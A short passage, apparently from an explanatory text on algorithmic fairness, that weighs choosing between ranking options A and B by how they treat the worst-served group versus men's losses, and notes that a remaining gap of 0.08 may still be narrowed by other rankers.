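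Of the options in the table, a platform that cares most about the worst-served group would choose B, while one that also counts men's losses could reasonably choose A. A platform that chooses A should keep looking for a better ranker, because the remaining gap of 0.08 is only the best result from the systems it has tried so far, and another might narrow it.
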